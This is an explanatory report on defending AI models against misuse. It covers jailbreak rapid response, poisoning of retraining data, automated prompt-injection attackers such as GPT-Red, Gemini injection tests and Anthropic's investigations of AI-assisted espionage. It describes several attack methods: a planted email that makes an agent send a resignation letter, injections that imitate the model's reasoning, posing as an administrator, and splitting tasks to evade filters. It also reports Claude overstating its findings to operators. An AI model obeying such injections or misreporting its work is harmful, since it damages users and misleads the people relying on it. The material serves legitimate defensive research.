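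Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, evaluating it took one to two hours, and putting it into production sometimes took days. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days of finding a jailbreak, but that attacks exposing a more basic weakness may need new defences that take weeks or months. It still expects to make regular updates, and says the cyber classifiers for Claude Fable 5, the model it withdrew and restored in 2026, may also change as it learns how they behave in real use.

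In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues propose a defense that needs no retraining. Their system stores safety examples and retrieves relevant ones when a prompt arrives, much as Guard Few-shot does. They found that even a minimal set of examples against a particular jailbreak could greatly improve a model's resistance to it. Judging by Anthropic's timings, retraining is already fast, so the main advantage would be a quicker release.

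### What a delay costs

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much detection and repair times matter. Suppose attackers use a new jailbreak 200 times an hour and half of their attempts succeed. The company takes 24 hours to detect the attack and another 12 to fix the vulnerability.

- 200 attempts × 0.5 = 100 successes an hour
- 100 successes × (24 + 12) hours = 3,600 successes before the fix

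Suppose the fix cuts the success rate 15-fold, from 50% to about 3.3%, and the attackers keep making 4,800 attempts a day. About 160 would succeed each day, down from 2,400, but after about 22 days these would add up to another 3,600 successes. The company therefore has to keep updating its defence after the first repair.

With the fix, attackers need an average of 30 attempts per success instead of two. The extra failures also give the company more chances to notice and ban their accounts.

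Halving the detection time from 24 hours to 12 would avoid 1,200 successes, twice as many as halving the repair time. By Anthropic's timings, a classifier takes 40 minutes to build and two hours to evaluate, which would allow about 270 successes at 100 an hour. If its release then takes three more days, that adds 7,200. A company in this position should work on detection and its release process before trying to speed up training.

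Real attacks don't arrive at a steady rate. If someone posts the jailbreak on a popular forum, attempts may rise sharply, with the most damage done in the last few hours before the fix. Each hour saved would then prevent more damage than the example suggests.

### Noticing a new attack

Repair can't begin until someone notices the attack. Anthropic uses offline monitoring, pays outside researchers $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, and hires companies to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. These measures should work well against people who want money or attention. A group that finds its own jailbreak and uses it quietly is harder to catch. Many other people are looking for universal jailbreaks to report or post, and Anthropic considers it unlikely that such a group would find a highly effective one well before they do. That seems plausible for amateurs, but less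 so for an organisation with skilled staff and no interest in a bounty.

Detectors also get worse as attacks change. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), an existing Meta classifier blocked 72 of 100 plainly harmful prompts but did substantially worse on jailbreak versions it had not seen in training. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured the decline over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

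Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own judgements of the latest prompts, without any new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of missed attacks from about 4% to 0.3%, which was as good as retraining on human labels. The result is surprising because a detector that trains on its own mistakes could easily repeat them. The method worked because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly enough for the detector to keep labelling them correctly. When the detector started with only a week of human-labelled data, it performed noticeably worse.

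Those jailbreaks were written by people in 2023, and the researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. Self-training fails if an entirely new kind of attack appears, because the detector will label it harmless and then learn from that label.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues developed a separate method that tests what a suspicious prompt does. If a prompt draws a harmful answer, a model separates the trick from the request and tries the trick with ten other harmful questions. A trick that produces at least five different kinds of harmful answer counts as a universal jailbreak. This method missed 4.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, so it was less accurate overall, but it caught some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained detector missed. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new threats for human analysts, who could then supply the first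 example that Rapid Response needs.

### When a few successes are tolerable

In the calculation above, 3,600 jailbreaks succeed before the company repairs anything. That would be a nuisance if each produced an insulting poem, but if each produced working malware, the repair would come too late for many people. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can directly cause substantial damage. It works better when an attacker needs help over a long period, or when people tend to test a new jailbreak on minor requests before dangerous ones.

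Anthropic's case for relying on fast repair depends on the first of these conditions. It expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon, for example, would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. On that basis, it can tolerate short periods when a jailbreak works. It expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days, or up to 73 days a year.

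Whether 73 days is acceptable depends on how much someone can learn from the model in a single day. Anthropic acknowledges that a novice might get a useful plan from the model in a short time and then carry it out over months without further help. It considers sustained advice much more valuable and provisionally leaves the shorter scenario out of its main analysis. This is the weakest part of the argument, because blocking a jailbreak doesn't stop someone from using a plan they have already saved.

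*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a company could examine the question quantitatively. Its hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly found jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them. The developer also promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month, restricting access if necessary.

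To check whether a month is quick enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated novices starting harmful projects at different times and then made all the safeguards fail at once. With their example settings, the estimated risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, which left enough time to respond. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so the result should not reassure anyone about a real system. The more useful finding is that whether developers can respond in time depends on the threat. Clymer and colleagues say that developers probably could not update their safeguards fast enough for harms that take only a few exchanges, and they leave that problem open. Developers need stronger blocking in advance for those cases.

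### Contaminated training examples

Retraining on observed attacks lets attackers write some of the material a defender learns from. In *Rapid Poison*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed that attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in an attack, which then contaminate the training examples generated from it.

The contamination could make the updated classifier block harmless requests that shared some feature, such as a subject or a style of formatting. It could also make the classifier pass jailbreaks that carried a chosen feature, including jailbreaks from strategies the defender had trained against. In *Rapid Poison*, contaminating 1% of the training data changed nearly all of the targeted decisions. Peng and colleagues' training set had roughly 10,000 to 12,000 examples, so 1% would be 100 to 120, which proliferation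 could produce from a single attack.

A defender can first treat every observed attack as hostile input and give the model that writes the variants access only to the text it needs. This reduces the danger but, as with any prompt injection, cannot remove it. The defender also has to check the variants. Reviewers can discard those that no longer use the original trick and look for an odd feature that many variants share. Automated filters help catch obvious anomalies, but *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that stealthy contaminated examples can look statistically normal.

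Another approach compares new examples with a small set that people have already verified. *SAGE* (2026) points out that incident response produces verified examples of both clean and contaminated data, and proposes using both, whereas existing defences keep only the clean ones. It also cites earlier research in which five defences of this kind collapsed when less than 1% of their supposedly clean examples were contaminated. Defenders should therefore build the verified set from independent sources, not from the output of the pipeline they want to check.

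The updated classifier needs its own tests before release. Testers should break down refusals of harmless requests by subject and style, and rerun old attacks with small changes in presentation, in case the classifier now lets them through because of an unrelated feature.

When these checks fail, good records let a company isolate suspicious examples and return to an earlier model version, though they don't prevent contamination. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* discusses keeping all training data for later audits as well as filtering it beforehand. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends linking each training item to its source, any later changes to it and the model version that used it.

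In the exposure example, spending six hours on these checks would allow another 600 successful attacks. A company can reduce that number by keeping the kind of quick temporary block that Microsoft recommends for the first hours in place while it checks the retrained classifier.

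## OpenAI's automated search for prompt injections

Rapid response begins when someone notices an attack, and by then the attack may have worked on real users. OpenAI also tries to find attacks before outsiders do, by training a model to invent them. Its best-known use of this method is to find prompt injections that work against ChatGPT Atlas, the web browser with a built-in AI agent that it launched in October 2025.

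### Why a browser agent is exposed

In agent mode, Atlas views web pages, clicks and types as the user would, often while logged in to the user's accounts. If a user asks it to summarise unread emails, it has to read emails from strangers. A prompt injection in one of them could get it to forward the user's tax documents, which it can already access.

An agent that obeys a planted instruction can send money or delete files, while a chatbot with no tools mostly gives a bad answer. Attackers can also choose where to plant the instruction, since the agent may read attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and any web page. Anthropic, which makes its own browser agent, also lists advertisements and the scripts that load with a page as places where instructions can be planted.

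Within days of Atlas's launch, Fortune (2025) reported that several outsiders had posted working attacks, including one that used the clipboard. OpenAI already offered a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode meant to keep users attentive while the agent works on sensitive sites.

### The hardening cycle

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker earns a reward when an attack succeeds, and so gradually learns what works. The cycle has five steps:

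1. The attacker writes a possible injection, such as an email.
2. A simulator runs the Atlas agent on a task in which it encounters the injection, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before submitting a final version.
4. OpenAI retrains the agent, giving priority to attacks that still beat it. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and the safety instructions the agent receives.
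5. The search begins again against the updated agent.

Reinforcement learning suits this search because an attack may take tens or hundreds of steps to cause harm, and its success is clear only at the end. OpenAI says most earlier automated red teaming found simpler failures, such as an agent producing a particular phrase or taking one wrong action.

OpenAI's attacker also has access to the agent's full reasoning, which the company hides from outside users. It can use this to find and rewrite the sentence that led the agent to treat an email as suspicious, whereas a criminal may never learn why an email failed. When OpenAI observes real attackers using a new technique, it can add that technique to the same cycle.

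OpenAI described one attack in detail. The attacker put an email in a user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that OpenAI trained the updated agent directly against attacks like this. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI strengthened ChatGPT Atlas with new protections against prompt injection attacks*, Atlas now detects such hidden instructions instead of silently carrying them out.

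OpenAI said that its attacker had found a new class of attacks, including strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, and that all Atlas users had received the retrained agent. It did not give attack success rates from before or after the update, or say how many attacks it had found, how long the repair took, or whether the retrained agent had become worse at ordinary tasks. The example is good evidence that the attacker can find serious flaws, but it shows little about how much safer Atlas became.

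OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, from the same month, did include prompt injection scores, but only for known attacks. VentureBeat pointed out that the card did not show how success rates changed when an attacker kept trying. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. Outside experts, quoted in the full headline of *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), more bluntly called the risks "a feature not a bug".

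### What Google DeepMind measured

Google DeepMind had already published the kind of figures missing from OpenAI's post. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of automated attacks that runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

In the main tests, a simulated user mentions something private, such as a passport number, and then asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains an injection. The attack counts as a success only if Gemini calls the function that passes the private information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the information in advance, and the same injection has to work across many different conversations.

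Against Gemini 2.0 with its defences removed, at least one of three attack methods succeeded in more than 70% of tests in every setting. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to develop. Google DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks paired with correct responses.

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% in attack success. Their figures show that this means percentage points, because the average success rate fell from about 89% to 42% across three attack methods and two scenarios. Results varied widely. The success rate of a method that adds random-looking text to the injection fell from 98.6% to zero in the calendar scenario, while that of a method that rewrites the injection in ordinary language fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues also think that Gemini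 2.5's greater general ability probably made it easier to attack in ordinary language.

Before running these tests, the team had tried 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. If the team had stopped there, it would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was much safer than it was. The injections had exploited weaknesses specific to the old model, and an attacker who could adapt to the new model soon found others. The difference between 18% and 94.6% is too large to ignore, although the two figures are not directly comparable because the tests used different tools.

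Shi and colleagues found the same problem with eight defences they added to Gemini 2.0. Attacks adapted to a defence did at least as well as fixed ones in 16 of 24 combinations. In the other eight, fixed attacks did better, perhaps because the defence gave the attack software misleading feedback without making Gemini any safer. Testers therefore need to use both adapted and fixed attacks.

One of the most effective defences was a simple warning, placed after the retrieved text, that told Gemini not to reveal private information. With the warning in place, the calendar attack that had succeeded 94.6% of the time succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5 and 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning and not from the retraining. But the warning could also stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues suspect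 that it would work less well against attacks that need several actions.

By this standard, OpenAI was right to use an adaptive attacker. But to judge the December update, outsiders would need to know how often new attacks succeeded against the retrained agent.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI published much more in July 2026, describing a stronger attacker called GPT-Red. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe training the attacker and several defending models together. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing the user's task, so a defender that refused everything would have gained little.

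In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. Adding defenders with different strengths made it look for each one's weakness. The full training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with people on a copy of a 2025 prompt injection competition. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. Some of its advantage probably came from practising on the target. The ordinary GPT-5.5 model roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without practice, and did much better when it could test its attempts first.

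GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100, offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This was a useful check because the Atlas cycle relies on attacks that work in simulation also working on live agents.

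OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One kind of attack imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks when they appeared directly in the chat, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability.

GPT-5.6 did less well on attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of its training. For some of these tests, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Its resistance across the held-out tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but many still got through. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks arriving through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed into the chat.

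### Success rates in 2026

Later agents did even better. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the results for its successor. OpenAI and the security firm Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 selected attacks. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists results for Google's models on a public benchmark from May 2026, before Gemini 4.

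| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, each attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | LivePI | 29.6% |

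On LivePI, Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 10.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had 27.2%, so Gemini was close to OpenAI's model of the time. The Gray Swan figures suggest that Opus 5 was harder to hijack than Astra, although the companies may not have used exactly the same attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

Opus 5's zero is impressive, but Opus 4.8 had already reached zero across 129 browser environments with safeguards on and extended reasoning off. The test may have become too easy to reveal the remaining weaknesses, and Opus 5 still failed some of Gray Swan's tests.

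The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) cites Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. A single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts the figure reached 78.6% without safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attack would have succeeded in almost every scenario within 25 attempts. About a fifth of the scenarios withstood all 200, so some must have been much easier to attack than others. A low average can therefore hide a few scenarios in which the agent is very easy to hijack.

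OpenAI's most demanding email tests targeted dots, its always-on agents, which launched in September 2026 and run on Astra. In each of 100 simulations, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red kept refining one email in response to the dot's behaviour, and failed in all 100 series of attempts. This is a strong result, but with only 100 series, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per series.

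### What an in-house attacker can miss

An automated attacker searches only the situations its developers give it. In training, GPT-Red could change one tool's output or a small set of files, and it had less practice with images and long conversations. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack it never tried.

Astra's results hint at this gap. The model resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, yet Gray Swan's attacks reached 8.5%. The scenarios differed, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a company that trains its model against its own attacker should expect the model to do unusually well against that attacker.

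Human testers also found problems with dots that the email tests had not. They posed as coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents, and gave dots very broad instructions. Most of their attacks failed, but the testing exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules and retested selected scenarios. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities because it judged that exploiting them would take a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

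An in-house automated attacker is probably most useful against the many people who will try variations on known tricks, since it can test far more variations and see why each one fails. It offers less assurance against a patient attacker with a new idea, so OpenAI has good reason to keep using human red teamers and outside firms as well.

### Limiting what an agent may do

A company can also assume that some injections will work and restrict what a hijacked agent can do. In the resignation case, logged-out mode would have kept the agent out of the inbox, but it would also have prevented the out-of-office reply. A confirmation request would have shown the user the resignation letter before the agent sent it. Most people would notice a resignation letter, but they might miss one changed digit in a bank account number, especially after approving twenty other requests that morning.

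OpenAI advises Atlas users to log in only when a task requires it, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to take whatever action their emails need. The advice is sensible, but it gives users more to supervise and makes the agent less convenient.

In OpenAI's tests of workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, confirmation rules reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. However, these rules are instructions to the model, so a successful injection might make it skip them. If the surrounding software lacks permission to send money, an injection cannot make the agent send it.

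WorkOS, which sells access-control software, makes a strong claim for this approach. Attackers never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts, and WorkOS attributes the contrast with the 78.6% success rate for screen control entirely to the actions available to the agent. The two settings also involved different tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of permissions. Still, it suggests that customers should ask for results from the setting in which they will use the agent.

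Shi and colleagues recommend combining training with controls outside the model. They cite CaMeL, a design that treats the model as untrusted and builds protection into the system around it. Training makes a hijacking less likely, while restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage if one happens. Both matter when attackers can easily send many messages. If an attacker sent 10,000 emails as effective as GPT-Red's, each to a different agent, a success rate of 0.21% would mean about 21 hijacked agents. That may be tolerable if the agents can only draft replies, but not if they can empty a bank account.

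## Anthropic's investigations of misuse campaigns

Confirmation requests and limited permissions protect a user from instructions that someone else has planted. They don't help when the user is the attacker, because the attacker chooses the agent's tools and approves its actions. In that case, the company that runs the model has to work out what the user is doing and close the account. If the user belongs to an organised group, the company also has to find the group's other accounts.

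Anthropic has a threat intelligence team that investigates misuse campaigns. The team's page, *Threat Intelligence*, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Two espionage campaigns show these steps in practice. Anthropic calls the groups behind them GTG-1002 and GTG-20006. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for anyone it observes abusing AI.

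### Two espionage campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group GTG-1002 used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed that the group breached a handful of them. Some news coverage confused targets with victims. CyberScoop's otherwise careful *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opened by reporting at least 30 breaches.

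Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes GTG-20006, a group that spied mainly on Ukraine's government, armed forces and diplomats, and on companies in the military drone business. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations, but not all of them were necessarily breached. The confirmed thefts include mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

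### Detecting and investigating

The team gets its leads from automated flags, the staff who enforce Anthropic's rules, outside intelligence partners and public sources. GTG-1002's operators avoided the flags for a while by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Their sustained activity triggered detection in mid-September 2025.

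The investigation took ten days, and the team used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. Bans can warn a group that someone is watching, but leaving the accounts open would have let the intrusions continue. The report gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long the group operated before anyone noticed.

Anthropic says less about how it found GTG-20006. It doesn't give the source of the first lead or the dates of the campaign, and says only that it disrupted all the operations in the report between December 2025 and August 2026. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic found the group through its own monitoring or through a warning from someone else.

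Outside warnings also help Anthropic find misuse. In another case in the same report, a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account that was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. In July 2026, Microsoft published findings on part of GTG-20006's activity, two months before Anthropic did, but the publication dates don't show which company noticed it first.

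### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of GTG-1002's tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to keep. In its announcement of the case, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

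The estimate leaves out the work of building the system. Jacob Klein, who leads the threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people built the framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He thought the campaign would otherwise have needed about ten people. Operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work. Claude greatly increased what skilled people could do in this campaign, but the case is poor evidence that people without those skills could have used Claude to run one.

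Anthropic gives no percentage for GTG-20006. The group used AI at every stage, from choosing phishing recipients to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person still made each targeting decision and otherwise stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows. Some jobs, such as renewing stolen access to accounts, ran on a schedule with nobody involved.

### Attribution

Anthropic has high confidence that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. Klein told CyberScoop that its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that its targets matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Almost any employer in the same time zone could keep similar office hours, so the overlap in infrastructure is probably stronger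 evidence. Klein said he could not disclose everything, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a prominent American model when they had their own private models. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to the US government. They may simply have thought Claude's coding ability was worth the risk.

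Anthropic is more cautious about GTG-20006, calling its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the group to what Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. The US government has connected Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Microsoft traced part of the activity to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard, according to Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026). This attribution is easier to trust than the Chinese one because Microsoft reached a similar conclusion from different data.

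Investigators need this kind of outside evidence more than they used to. Anthropic now considers an operation's sophistication an unreliable sign of state involvement, because criminals and lone activists can get the same technical help from a model.

### Bans, repairs and warnings

After finding GTG-1002, Anthropic banned its accounts, improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks and began prototyping an early detection system for autonomous attacks. It also notified the authorities and industry partners, as well as affected organisations "as appropriate".

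The 2026 report describes Anthropic's response to GTG-20006 only in a general statement that covers every case. Anthropic says it disrupted each operation, used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. The report does not name the authorities or say how many of the 20-odd organisations received a warning.

A group banned from one company's models can switch to another's. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), OpenAI confirmed in October 2025 that it had disrupted a threat actor that Anthropic had also reported. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Rival developers therefore have good reason to share findings, and some do so through the Frontier Model Forum.

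### Malware that its operators could rebuild automatically

GTG-20006 matters to defenders mainly because of how it responded when its malware was detected. Security products recognise much malware by its signature, a distinctive pattern in the file. Once a security company has a signature, it can block that version on all its customers' computers, and the attackers have to change the malware before they can use it again. Skilled people used to have to make those changes, so each detection slowed an attacker down.

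GTG-20006 automated this work. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it.

The faster attackers can rewrite their malware, the less time each detection stops it for. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a security company takes two days to find and block each new version, and the attackers take ten days to rewrite it by hand. The malware then works for two days out of every twelve, or 17% of the time. If AI cuts the rewriting to four hours, the malware works for 48 hours out of every 52, or 92% of the time, even though the security company is as fast as before.

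Anthropic doesn't say how long GTG-20006 needed for a rebuild, only that capable attackers can now outpace defenders "at least in theory", so the real change may be smaller than in this example. The direction is still clear enough for defenders to rely less on signatures. Security teams can also look for actions that new code doesn't hide, such as the export of an entire mailbox. Older precautions remain useful too, since every operation in the report relied on familiar methods such as phishing, using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment.

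### Attacks on a stolen key

Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of opening their own accounts. An API key is a code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from several organisations they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. According to Anthropic, the thieves took all the Anthropic keys from customers' systems and never compromised Anthropic's own systems.

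A stolen key gives a criminal free computing and something to resell. It also helps hide the criminal, because the attack appears to come from a legitimate customer. In another case, a lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and spread the work over many stolen keys so that it blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

These thefts undermine monitoring that relies on an account's history, because the thief's requests appear under the owner's long record of honest use. Banning the account would cut off an innocent customer, so cancelling the key is better, but someone has to notice the theft first. Anthropic doesn't explain what ended the three weeks of use. The owner may have been in the best position to notice, because an unexpected rise in the bill can reveal a stolen key even when the requests look normal.

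A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 stole keys from one AI vendor and then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to get it failed.

### Alibaba's distillation campaign

The 2026 report also accuses seven Chinese laboratories of illicit distillation. Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, more than nine times the 16 million in its February accusations. The operators wanted the reasoning Claude produces before an answer, and Anthropic says they used it to help train three versions of Qwen.

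The report gives totals for five of the seven laboratories. The totals cover different periods, so the last column shows an approximate daily average, which assumes that "between May and July" means all three months.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
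| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half as high.

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or around 850 a day per account. The accounts in the February cases averaged only about 670 exchanges each in total. Such heavy daily use should be easier to notice, although automated coding tools can also generate hundreds of requests a day.

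When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts so that it can act against all of them at once. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity. Other measures make the stolen answers less useful. For example, Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full, and specialised classifiers block requests that look like attempts to extract the full text.

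The best evidence that these defenses work comes from the Zhipu case. Anthropic says that Zhipu's researchers tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The safeguards on Anthropic's best model seem to have worked, but the attackers could still turn to other models.

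Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the individual totals, and the company competes with the laboratories it accuses. The general accusation has wider support, since the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory in the same week, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

### A year of banned accounts

Individual cases reveal little about how attackers usually use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected these from a larger set of accounts banned in that period because they had enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques.

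The researchers compared the accounts using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that many security teams use. It groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data. For each account, the researchers summarized its activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

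They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so working malware with no known victim would score zero. Adding them gives such cases a score above zero, which suits a company that wants to intervene before there is a victim. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

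Most of the activity was preparation. The researchers found that 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to another inside a compromised network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of that gap may come from how the score is calculated, since a user already inside a victim's network will tend to rate higher for impact.

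Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the number of techniques an account used, a traditional sign of a dangerous attacker, correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so an analyst who took a wide range of techniques as a sign of expertise would often be wrong.

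#### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The study found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. AI use also shifted towards work inside compromised networks. Searches for valid accounts there rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Their percentages imply about 0.5 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and about 1.3 in the second. If the real mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at finding and documenting riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones, to produce this change.

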